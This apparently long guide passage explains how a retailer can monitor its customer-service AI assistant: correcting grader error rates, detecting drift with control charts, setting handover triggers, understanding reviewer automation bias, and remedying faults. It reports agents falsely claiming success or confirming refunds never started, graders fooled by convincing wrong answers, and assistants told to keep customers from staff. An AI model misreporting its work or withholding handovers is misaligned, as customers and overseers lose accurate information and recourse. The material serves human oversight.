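The grader flags 5.5% of all conversations, nearly three times the true error rate, and only 29% of the flagged conversations contain an error. The 4% false-alarm rate is low, but it produces many false flags because it applies to 39,200 conversations without errors.

The retailer can work backwards from the flagged share. Flags come from two sources, wrong conversations that the grader catches and acceptable ones that it flags by mistake:

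flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the retailer's numbers, this is (0.0552 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.0152 / 0.76 = 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. That paper treats a correct answer as a "positive", so anyone who uses its software to count errors has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

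The result depends heavily on specificity. If specificity is really 95%, the same 2,208 flags imply a true rate of 0.7%, or about 280 wrong conversations; if it is 97%, they imply 3.3%, or about 1,300. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that when violations are rare, false positives cause most of the error in the measured rate. It also warns against estimating a grader's error rates from whatever labelled cases are at hand. Conversations behind complaints, for example, are likely to be harder to judge than ordinary ones.

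The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the grader distinguishes wrong from acceptable. It is 0.76 here, and would be zero for a grader that flagged at random. The figures in *PROBE* give a sensitivity of about 90%, a specificity of about 27% and a denominator of only 0.17. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the denominator before trusting any corrected rate, and treating all estimates with more caution when it is low.

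Staff have to read many conversations to measure specificity well enough. Suppose they have read 3,200 random conversations and compared their verdicts with the grader's. They would know specificity to within about 0.7 points, and the corrected error rate would lie between about 1.1% and 2.9%. Counting the errors in the same conversations would give a narrower range of 1.5% to 2.5%, so the retailer should rely on the human count for the overall error rate. Under a condition that Lee and colleagues derive, the corrected score would beat the human count only if specificity reached just over 99%. They tested seven graders on a public set of chatbot comparisons and found that none would have beaten human labels alone, though one did on an easier task.

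The retailer can still get some extra precision from the grader by combining the two:

combined rate = error rate in the human-read sample + λ × (flagged share of all conversations − flagged share of the sample)

If the sample contains a smaller share of flagged conversations than the whole month, it probably contains too small a share of errors too, so the second term raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the flags track real errors. In Fiedler's simulations, a method of this type called PPI++ stayed reliable as graders got worse. With the retailer's grader, it would make 400 human-read conversations about as informative as 510 without it.

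### Why human labels must be renewed

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the assistant's accuracy changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That condition often fails when the assistant changes, because a new version makes different mistakes.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) tested this with three graders on 35 coding agents whose work other software had already checked by running it. One grader accepted between 2% and 69% of the failed work, depending on the agent. All three were more likely to accept failures from the more capable agents. Correcting the score of a newer version of an agent with error rates measured on an older one raised the average error in comparing the two from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

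The customer service evidence in Jiapeng Li's study is more limited, covering two older agents on 155 simulated airline and retail tasks, but it supports the same conclusion. Each of the four graders made different errors depending on which agent it judged. One reversed a nine-point difference between the agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored.

The retailer therefore needs fresh human labels to re-estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity after any change to the model, the instructions or the grader. Otherwise, the grader could flag fewer errors just because a new model words its wrong answers more convincingly, and the model could appear to be an improvement.

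### Dividing the work between graders and readers

Reading all 2,208 flagged conversations would take about 370 hours a month. Staff should first read those in which the grader detects a critical failure, such as money promised but not paid, and then the doubtful cases. A case is doubtful if the grader's verdict is "cannot tell", changes on a second run, or differs from another model's verdict.

People should also decide questions on which reviewers tend to disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. The automated grader was less accurate when they agreed less. Where all five agreed, it scored 0.93 when giving yes-or-no verdicts and 0.63 when using a rating scale, which has more possible wrong answers.

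People also need to read a random share of the conversations that the grader passed. If staff read only what it flags, they will never learn about a kind of error that it always misses, and they can't estimate the grader's sensitivity. In an extreme case reported by Zhang and colleagues, the automatic check flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a true rate from zero flags. Reading passed conversations turns up few errors. The 37,792 passed conversations contain 160, so someone who read 400 of them would find one or two. The retailer's monthly random sample already includes passed conversations, provided nobody removes them to save time.

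Sensitivity takes longest to measure because errors are rare. To estimate it within about ten percentage points, the retailer needs about 60 confirmed errors from randomly selected conversations. At a 2% error rate, that means reading about 3,000 conversations.

### A control chart for the error rate

The retailer also wants to know when the assistant gets worse. Walter Shewhart developed the control chart in the 1920s to separate real changes in a factory's output from chance variation. It plots a count over time against a limit that chance alone would rarely cross.

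Suppose the retailer now has people read 400 random conversations a week, which keeps nearly two reviewers busy full time. At a 2% error rate they find eight errors in an average week. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average:

standard deviation = √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8

limit = 8 + 3 × 2.8 = 16.4

An alarm goes off when reviewers find 17 or more errors in a week. If the error rate hasn't changed, this happens about once in 300 weeks. If the rate doubles to 4%, reviewers find 16 errors in an average week, and the chance of an alarm in any one week is about 43%. The retailer would then wait a little over two weeks on average for an alarm, with a one-in-ten chance of missing the change for four weeks in a row. If the rate rises only to 3%, the average wait is about ten weeks, during which nearly 1,000 more customers than usual would receive wrong answers.

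The chart is slow to detect small changes because it treats each week separately. Six weeks with 13 errors each would raise no alarm, although together they are strong evidence of a problem. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the evidence up. Each week the retailer adds the number of errors above ten, which is halfway between the normal eight and the 12 it would expect at a 3% error rate. Weeks with fewer than ten errors reduce the sum, but it never falls below zero:

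new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + errors this week − 10)

An alarm goes off when the sum reaches ten. The table shows invented data for consecutive weeks after the error rate has risen to 3%.

| Week | Errors in 400 conversations | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 13 | 10, alarm |

The highest weekly count is 14, so the control chart would never have raised an alarm. With these settings, the cumulative sum also gives roughly one false alarm in 300 weeks, but it detects a rise to 3% in about five weeks on average, compared with ten for the control chart. The two charts take about equally long to detect a doubling of the error rate. A sudden breakdown that produced 25 errors in a week would set off both at once. The retailer can run both on the same counts without any extra reading.

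The grader's flags react much faster because they cover every conversation. The assistant handles about 9,200 conversations a week, and the grader normally flags about 510 of them. The chart's upper limit, which allows for chance variation, is about 575. If the error rate doubles, weekly flags rise to about 650, and the chart will almost certainly trip in the first week. However, flags would also rise to about 600 if the assistant stayed the same and the grader's specificity slipped from 96% to 95%. The grader gives the retailer early warning, and the human-read sample helps establish whether customers are really getting worse answers.

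### Telling one kind of drift from another

An error rate can rise because customers ask more of the harder questions, even if the assistant answers every type of question as well as before. Suppose a quarter of conversations are about returns, where the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and the rest are simpler questions with a 1% error rate. The overall error rate is 2%, but it rises to 3% if returns grow to half of conversations.

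| Period | Share about returns | Error rate, returns | Error rate, others | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| After a product recall | 50% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| After a faulty change to the returns file | 25% | 9% | 1% | 3% |

The overall error rate is 3% in both later periods. To tell the two cases apart, the retailer recalculates the overall rate using the baseline topic shares and each topic's new error rate. After the recall, this gives 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%, the same as the baseline, so only the mix of questions has changed. After the faulty file, it gives 3%, so the answers have got worse. The recall still matters because 400 more customers a month now receive wrong answers, but staff don't need to search for a fault in a system that hasn't changed.

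Graders are well suited to counting topics. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) compared automatic labels for retail conversations with 12,980 human-labelled records. The automatic labels for topic and customer intent scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels, although only one person had labelled each record. Error rates by topic are harder to estimate. A weekly sample of 400 contains about 100 conversations on returns, with only five errors in a normal week, so the retailer has to combine several weeks or read extra conversations on the topic it suspects.

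Two other changes can look like a decline in the assistant, and each source of drift needs its own check:

| What changed | How the retailer can tell |
|---|---|
| The questions | Topic shares have moved, but error rates within each topic have not |
| The answers | The assistant answers the same weekly test questions differently from before |
| The right answer | The assistant's replies are the same as before, but the policy or the law has a newer date |
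| The grader | Its verdicts change on old conversations that people have already labelled |

The topic check can miss a change within a topic, such as when customers who used to ask about returning lamps start asking about returning opened light bulbs. Staff have to read some conversations to notice this. The change in the third row can also cause grading errors, because a grader that still uses last month's policy will keep passing answers that became wrong when the policy changed.

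The check in the fourth row comes from *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026). Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of conversations. The grader then rescores a few of them at regular intervals. The conversations and labels never change, so a shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the labels means the grader has changed. In tests on general chatbot answers, this method detected a switch to another version of the grading model in all 60 runs. When a stricter grading instruction lowered the scores, it correctly attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs.

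This fixed set detects changes in the grader, but the retailer still needs fresh labels to measure how accurate the grader is now. As Jiapeng Li points out, judging the old conversations as it used to doesn't prove that the grader is accurate on a new assistant's answers.

A problem in one topic can also go unnoticed in the overall error rate. If warranty questions make up 2% of conversations and their error rate jumps from 2% to 20%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%. Yitao Li simulated a mild decline limited to one topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected it, but a single monitor for all topics never did, even when the more expensive of two graders checked 30% of conversations.

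### False alarms from watching many measures

Separate monitors for each topic, language and channel bring more false alarms. If the retailer watches 20 measures every week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one false alarm in about 64% of weeks (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the measures vary independently. Staff who investigate and find nothing most weeks will soon stop investigating.

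Stricter limits reduce false alarms but make real changes harder to catch. If all 20 measures behaved like the control chart above, with an alarm at 17 errors, the retailer would get a false alarm about every 15 weeks. Moving the alarm to 19 errors would reduce that to one about every 90 weeks, but the chance of catching a doubled error rate in a given week would fall from 43% to about 25%. A sensible compromise is to choose a few measures in advance, such as the overall error rate and unpaid refunds, and always act on their alarms. When another measure triggers an alarm, staff read a new random sample of conversations from the affected group. They shouldn't use the conversations that triggered the alarm to confirm it, because those were selected for being unusual.

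Checking one measure very often leads to false alarms, just as checking many measures does. A common method compares recent scores with older ones each time a new score arrives, and raises an alarm whenever the difference would have less than a 5% chance of arising at random. Yitao Li ran this test on streams of scores in which nothing had changed. It raised a false alarm on 75% of them, because it checks hundreds of times and each check has a small chance of error.

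*Who Drifted* remedies this with a test that stays valid however often someone checks the scores. It works like a series of bets that the scores have changed, starting with $1. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, so the $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to $20. Setting the alarm at $20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, even if the software checks after every conversation. In the same experiments, a variant of the cumulative-sum chart, with a limit calibrated on unchanged data, also kept false alarms under control, but it caught a real switch to a more lenient grading model only 8% of the time. A retailer without a statistician can get most of the protection by reading its charts on one fixed day a week.

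## When a person should take over a live conversation or decision

Employees who read samples and charts learn about wrong answers after customers have received them. An employee who steps in earlier can prevent some of the harm, but the retailer can't assign a person to all 40,000 conversations. It has to decide in advance which ones need a person, and that person must have the time and authority to change the result.

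### Approval, handover and supervision

Approval means the assistant prepares an action, such as a refund, and waits for an employee to accept or reject it. In a handover, an employee takes over the conversation and finishes it. Under supervision, an employee watches many conversations at once and steps into those that seem to be going wrong.

| Arrangement | Failures it can stop | Failures it can't stop |
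|---|---|---|
| Approval | A refund on the wrong order, or a mistaken cancellation | A wrong answer that involves no action, a wrong refusal, or a confirmed refund that the assistant never started |
| Handover | A conversation that goes in circles, or a request the assistant can't settle | An error that neither the customer nor the software notices |
| Supervision | Growing frustration, or the same fault in many conversations at once | An error that appears only when someone looks up the order or the policy |

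Refusals are easy to overlook when deciding what a person should review. If the assistant wrongly tells the customer with the cracked lamp that she isn't entitled to a refund, it takes no action, so nothing reaches the employee who approves refunds. A retailer that checks only outgoing payments protects its own money but does nothing for her, so it should send some refusals to the same queue.

A program works better than a person for catching a refund that the assistant confirms but never starts, because it can hold the reply until the payment system returns a refund number. Where no such check is possible, software can choose what people review. In tests in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, simple statistical classifiers found four to eight times as many false reports of success as the best AI grader did, for the same amount of human review.

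### What should trigger a handover

| Trigger | A possible rule at the retailer | Who the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | Hand over at the first clear request | Customers who don't know they can ask |
| The system is uncertain | Hand over types of request with a high measured error rate | Customers who get a confident wrong answer to an easy question |
| The same question recurs | Hand over after two failed answers | Customers who leave after one |
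| Distress or vulnerability | Hand over when a customer mentions illness, debt or bereavement, or is plainly upset | Customers who say little |
| Money or legal rights | Hand over refunds above $100, injuries and disputed refusals | Customers who each lose a small amount |

A customer's request for a person is the easiest trigger to recognise, but a deployer can instruct its assistant to delay or refuse the transfer. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of customer service agents at a fictional bank, an agent that is able to handle the problem must keep trying to help until the customer has asked for a person four times, unless a more specific rule applies. The telecom agent in *τ²-Bench* (2025) may transfer a customer "if and only if" it can't handle the request itself. A high score on such tests shows that a model follows transfer rules, including rules that keep customers away from staff. Aside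 from any legal right customers may have to reach a person, a retailer that wants to know where its assistant fails has good reason to transfer them at the first request.

Systems recognise explicit wording fairly well. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A separate model looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and directs those customers to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. On test phrases, more than 90% of its handovers were needed, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed it, but real customers may not use such phrases. When bank experts and an AI grader gave yes-or-no ratings of whether conversations showed empathy or were likely to frustrate a customer, they agreed only about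 60% of the time, little better than chance.

Frustration is harder still to detect on the phone, because many systems analyse only a transcript. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) examined calls between eye patients and an automated clinical assistant. About 59% of the patients' replies were one or two words long. In 30 calls, human listeners had marked 39 one-word replies as frustrated, and each of five models caught only three or four of them from the transcript. Given the audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 when told to attend to how the patient spoke, but only four when the instruction didn't mention delivery. Audio doesn't reliably help, since a newer Gemini model did worse overall with audio than with text.

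The researchers picked some of these calls because they were likely to contain frustration, and the listeners could hear the surrounding conversation while the models judged each reply alone. The figures therefore don't show how much frustration a phone service misses overall. But they suggest that a phone assistant should offer to transfer callers to a person at fixed points in the call instead of waiting to detect annoyance.

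When a customer repeats questions, counting them is more dependable than judging the customer's mood. The customer service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* counts clarifying questions and requests for a person. The language model can propose a handover, but fixed rules determine whether it happens, using those counts rather than a single keyword. The counts reset when the subject changes, so a customer whose rewording looks like a new subject could have to start again.

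Uncertainty is the least reliable trigger for a handover if the retailer lets the model judge it. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and let them act or pass the decision to a person. The models were right 75–80% of the time on average, but their choices implied an expected accuracy of 76–97%. The accuracy at which a model acted in half of cases also varied. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. A retailer that changes models could therefore see handovers rise or fall sharply under the same instructions.

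The researchers also tested remedies. Telling a small Qwen model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking a person barely helped. Also letting it reason at length raised its share of correct choices from 62% to 79%, and GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87%. Further training brought the Qwen model to almost 100%, but this fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure given with each case. These weren't customer service tasks, but the remedy should carry over. The retailer can measure the error rate for each type of request from the samples that people have read, and have a program apply the limit.

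### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an approval takes an employee eight minutes and costs $4, and a wrong decision costs $80. If the chance of error is p, acting without a check costs p × $80 on average. The check is worthwhile when

p × $80 > $4, so when p > 4/80 = 5%

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a limit of this kind gives the lowest expected cost if the estimate of p is accurate. The assistant's overall error rate of 2% is below the limit, so checking every conversation would cost more than it saves. But in the stratified sample, 6% of the 2,000 high-stakes conversations contained errors. Checking all of them would cost $8,000 and could prevent losses of $9,600 (120 × $80).

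The 5% limit assumes that the employee catches every error. If she catches only a share s, the limit rises to 5%/s. The two reviewers in the earlier example each caught about 57% of the other's errors. At that rate, the limit is 8.8% and the checks would prevent only about $5,500 of losses, so the retailer would have to improve them or limit them to riskier requests.

The result depends even more on whose losses the $80 includes. A wrongly refused refund on the $60 lamp costs the customer the $60 and perhaps $20 worth of time and trouble, for a total of $80. The retailer loses none of that, though the occasional complaint or lost customer might cost it $10 on average. If it counts only its own losses, the limit becomes 4/10, or 40%, and it would leave all the high-stakes conversations unchecked. The retailer has no right to set the $60 it kept against the customer's loss, because it owed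 her that money. If it counted the $60 as a gain, it would never check a refusal.

The retailer bears the loss when it pays a refund by mistake, and the limit is 4/60, or about 7%. A retailer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to check generous decisions and let harsh ones through. To avoid this, it should write down whose losses count before anyone does the calculation. Cases involving some harms, such as an injury from a faulty lamp, should always go to a person, regardless of the calculation.

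### What happened when people took over at Alibaba

The best field evidence comes from Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI system on standard requests while they still handled other chats themselves. Software alerted them when a customer seemed frustrated or a request went beyond the system's abilities, and they could also step in without an alert.

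The table compares 11,069 AI chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| How the takeover began | Share of AI chats | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a request beyond the system's abilities | 44% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged frustration | 9% | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
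| Nobody took over | 35% | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Workers made up for the system's technical limits, although the chats took longer. They did much worse with customers whom the software had flagged as frustrated. These alerts usually came late in the chat, and workers then sent fewer messages (8.9 on average, compared with about 10 after other takeovers) and took less initiative in finding a solution. Wang and colleagues think workers believed these chats could not be saved. When workers decided for themselves to step in, they did so earlier and tried harder.

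Part of the gap probably reflects the customers' anger rather than how well the workers handled the chats they took over. The researchers matched chats on the customer's mood at the start, but the matched human chats included many in which the customer never became angry. Pay may also have reduced the workers' effort, because Alibaba paid them by volume alone for these standard requests and offered a quality bonus only for the other chats. That gave workers no financial reason to save a chat that was going badly, but it can't explain why frustrated customers received less effort than customers with technical problems.

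The last row shows that customers whose chats nobody took over gave much lower ratings, even though they didn't come back more often. Supervision missed this problem, which the researchers attribute to how the AI system communicates. Only 17% of chats in the experiment received a rating, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Ratings for the chats that supervising workers handled themselves rose slightly, by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched away from them less often. This favors giving the same people both jobs. Full-time supervisors might notice frustration sooner, but they would deal mostly with unhappy customers and could lose their knowledge of ordinary cases. The experiment didn't test full-time supervisors, so we don't know which arrangement works better. Either way, the number of simultaneous chats has to stay small. Workers at Taobao handled about three at once,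 and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research showing that oversight gets worse when one operator monitors several systems under time pressure.

### How many people the retailer needs

If 10% of the retailer's conversations go to a person and each takes eight minutes, the work comes to

40,000 × 0.10 × 8 minutes = 32,000 minutes, or about 530 hours a month

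That is the work of a little over three full-time employees, but hiring three wouldn't be enough, because customers don't arrive at even intervals. If the service is open 12 hours a day, or 360 hours a month, about 11 handovers arrive in an average hour. With two employees on duty, customers would wait almost ten minutes on average, according to Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and customers who don't give up. With three, the average wait would fall to a little over one minute, but keeping three on duty throughout takes 1,080 paid hours a month, twice the amount of actual work. In an hour with 22 handovers, even three employees would be busy for 176 of their 180 minutes, and the queue would grow quickly.

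Approving the 2,000 high-stakes decisions would add 270 hours. The 10% share of chats that people take over is also an assumption. At Taobao, workers took over 65% of the AI chats. The same share at the retailer would require almost 3,500 hours a month. Taobao's system dates from 2024, and a newer one should need less help, but the retailer should measure the share in a small trial before deciding how many people to employ.

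A vendor's accuracy figure is a poor guide to staffing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems that had almost the same accuracy when working alone. For both to reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At the retailer, that difference would mean about 3,800 more conversations for people to review each month.

### Why reviewers miss errors

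Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that they believed an AI system had taken from company reports. The workers caught 82% of wrong digits but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. A wrong refund decision usually resembles the second kind, since the amount looks normal and the mistake lies in how the assistant applied the policy. If the retailer's employees also caught 31%, the limit for a worthwhile check would rise from 5% to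 16%. Trained employees should do better than online workers who had just learned the rules, but the retailer would have to measure by how much.

A reviewer's confidence doesn't show that they have checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote short programs. They fixed 28 of the 71 faults that the automatic checks didn't detect, and rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases they missed. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairs.

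Attention also fades when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people detected fewer signals as the signals became rarer and the monitoring period grew longer. At a 6% error rate, an employee who approves everything unread is right 94% of the time, so her record looks excellent. A visible failure seems to restore attention only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that immediately followed an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between them. These numbers are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

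People can also trust a system too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from both the US Military Academy and the general public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The retailer should therefore count the good refunds its reviewers block as well as the bad decisions they approve.

Researchers have tested several remedies:

- **Deciding first.** Earlier studies cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI system's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. An employee could read the complaint and the order, choose to refund or refuse, and only then see the assistant's choice.
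- **Evidence instead of explanations.** The same paper cites findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, and reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The policy passage and the order record are therefore more useful to a reviewer than the assistant's reasons.
- **Bonuses.** Beck and colleagues offered extra pay to the most accurate 10% of half their participants, and it made no meaningful difference.
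- **Less work for each correction.** Participants who had to enter the right figure after rejecting a wrong one rejected fewer. Their overall accuracy didn't suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures.
- **Feedback.** In the programming study, the share of hidden faults that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their first results. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain.

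These measures help only employees who are free to disagree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight, including that reviewers train on cases known to be wrong and can override the system without hurting their careers when the employer measures throughput. A retailer that gives reviewers a daily quota, or blames them for a lower containment rate, breaks the second condition even if its written policy invites them to object. Reviewers also need to see the order, the payment and the policy on one screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems.

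The retailer can train employees and measure how well they catch errors by adding invented cases with known errors to the approval queue. If an employee catches 12 of 20, her catch rate is roughly 60%, and the retailer can use that figure in the approval rule. The payment system must recognise these cases so that no money moves.

### What a good handover includes

Suppose a customer wants to return a cracked $240 lamp, and the amount is above the assistant's limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the handover include the original request word for word, what the system has tried and achieved, the reason for the handover, the full state of the task, and a suggested next step. The employee would see the customer's own words and photographs, the order, the replacement the customer declined, and a note that no refund has started. The guide adds that software should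 clearly label the suggested step as a suggestion. To limit over-reliance on it, the retailer could hide the suggestion until the employee has read the rest.

The customer needs an estimate of her wait based on the current queue. She should be able to leave and get an answer by email without losing her place. One named employee should be responsible for the case until she has her money or a refusal with reasons, and should pass it to a named colleague if their shift ends first. That employee also needs the authority to approve the $240, so that the customer doesn't have to wait again for someone else to approve it.

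Some replies are recorded as handovers but don't connect the customer with a person. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a test for this. A live transfer counts as a connection, as does a support ticket that a human specialist will handle. A phone number, an email address or a link to a general help page doesn't, because the customer still has to make contact. By this standard, sending a fraud victim to a phone line, as NatWest's assistant may do, is only a referral, even if it is the right response.

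AI graders can distort the records in the other direction. In tests for *MM-tau-p²* (2026), an agent correctly found that a locked SIM card was causing a customer's phone problem and transferred him to a person because it couldn't unlock the card. Given identical instructions, graders running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 sometimes counted this as a success and sometimes as a failure. If the retailer uses such scores to choose between two versions of its assistant, it could pick the one that fails to transfer customers it can't help. The grader's criteria should state that a necessary handover is a success.

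### When the AI service is down

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at about the same time, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives details from the companies' status pages. Anthropic reported that several Claude models had errors until 9:16 a.m. Pacific time, including for businesses that connect to them directly, and blamed an infrastructure problem. OpenAI traced errors in ChatGPT and its coding tool to a routing fault that began at about 7:43 a.m. It fixed the fault at about 8:17, but more errors followed. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

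A second model from another developer is a sensible backup, but a retailer that used Claude with Grok in reserve could have lost both that morning. Backspace's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026), an advertisement by a South African telecoms company, asks who is responsible for unresolved queries during such an outage and how customers can reach the business. The telecoms company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the retailer still needs to settle both questions before the next outage.

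In three hours, about 330 customers would normally start a conversation with the retailer's assistant. Three employees, spending eight minutes on each customer, could help 67 of them. The retailer therefore needs a simple form that works without any language model, takes an order number and contact details, and promises a reply by a stated time. The form and the phone line shouldn't depend on the vendor's software. Staff should deal first with injuries, payments the customer didn't authorise and orders about to ship to the wrong address. If a customer's returns period ends that day, the retailer should count her request as made when she first tried to get in touch.

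Employees should search separately for conversations that broke off halfway, because the assistant may have started a refund without telling the customer, or told her about one it never started. When the service returns, an employee should check every unfinished conversation against the payment system before the assistant retries any of those refunds.

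## Correcting faults, helping affected customers and updating the system

Suppose the retailer shortened its returns period from 30 days to 14, but nine days and 12,000 conversations later the assistant is still searching the old returns page. A customer writes in because the warehouse has refused to take back a lamp she received 20 days ago. She attaches the chat in which the assistant told her she had 30 days. The retailer now has to stop the wrong answers, find everyone else who received one, and make sure the next policy change doesn't cause the same problem.

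### Judging severity and stopping the harm

The employee who opens the complaint doesn't know how many customers the fault has affected, and the number grows while she finds out. A written severity scale lets her act on two things she does know: how much a customer could lose and whether the assistant is still giving the wrong answer. The number of complaints is a poor guide to how many customers are affected because, under the earlier assumptions, only 3% of wrong answers lead to a complaint.

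| Severity | What staff know | First step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Someone could get hurt, or money or personal data is going to the wrong person | Disable the tool involved, or the whole assistant | 15 minutes |
| Serious | Customers are losing money or a right, and the fault is still live | Send the topic to employees | One hour |
| Moderate | Wrong answers cost customers time but little money | Correct the document or instruction, then test it | One working day |
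| Minor | The tone or layout is poor | Add it to the list for the next update | Next planned update |

The deadlines are only suggestions, but the old returns page is clearly a serious fault. It will turn out to have misled 150 customers in nine days, about 17 a day, so waiting until tomorrow's meeting to decide would let it mislead about 17 more.

The best first step depends on the fault. If the assistant is paying refunds twice, staff can disable the refund tool and let the assistant keep answering questions. If a recent change to the instructions, model or software caused the fault, they can return to the previous version. That wouldn't help in the retailer's case, because the previous version used the same outdated page. The retailer removes the page from the assistant's search and sends questions about the returns period to employees. They handle about 67 of these conversations a day,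 which takes about nine hours at eight minutes each.

The employee on duty needs permission to do this alone, and a switch that works when the vendor's support desk is closed. Huo and colleagues include rollback procedures in their pre-launch checklist, and the retailer should also rehearse them. Staff should copy the traces from the nine days to a separate store so that routine deletion doesn't remove the evidence.

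### Finding the cause

A few traces are enough to explain this fault. The search program retrieved the old page, and the model applied it correctly, so rewriting the instructions or changing the model wouldn't help. In longer tasks, the cause can be much harder to locate. Huo and colleagues describe traces of 50 to 200 steps in which a mistake at step 7 may not become visible until step 50, and report that even the best models are only modestly accurate at identifying the step responsible. Because the same request can produce different results, staff can't conclude that a fault is gone after failing to reproduce it once.

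The retailer still has to find out why the page was out of date. Suppose the legal team changed the website and didn't know that the assistant used a separate copy. If staff replace only that file, the next change to delivery charges will cause the same kind of error. Other copies of the 30-day rule may also exist in the help pages or the assistant's instructions. Before the assistant answers customers' questions about returns again, staff should search for those copies and ask it about the returns period at least 29 times in different words, as with test customers.

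### Searching for everyone affected

A look-back is a search of past conversations for everyone affected by a newly discovered fault. The search should start from when the policy changed, even though the first complaint came more than a week later. If the traces record which documents the assistant retrieved, a program can list every conversation that used the old page. At the retailer, it finds 600 conversations. Without those records, staff would have to search for words such as "return" and "30 days", and would miss a customer who asked whether it was too late to get her money back.

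The search may be incomplete, because another copy of the rule could have reached customers. Staff can check by reading 300 random conversations from the other 11,400. If none contains the error, up to about 1% of them, or 114 conversations, could still contain it by the rule of three. That is a large number compared with the 150, so a clean sample of this size is reassuring only if the search was sound.

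Reading the 600 takes less time than an ordinary review because reviewers only have to check whether the assistant gave the customer the wrong deadline. At two minutes each, this takes 20 hours. Reviewers find 150 misadvised customers. The other 450 asked about postage, labels or damaged goods, and the deadline made no difference to them. When a reviewer can't tell, she should count the customer as affected, since a mistake would only mean sending one unnecessary email.

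Under the earlier assumptions, four or five of the 150 customers would have complained. A retailer that helped only those customers would leave about 145 others with a promise that its warehouse would not keep. The weekly control charts would probably not have raised an alarm yet, because 150 wrong answers in 12,000 conversations add only 1.25 percentage points to the error rate.

### Putting customers right

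The 150 customers are in different positions:

| Situation | Customers | What the retailer owes them |
|---|---|---|
| Still within 14 days, nothing sent back | 80 | A correction, and the 30 days they were promised |
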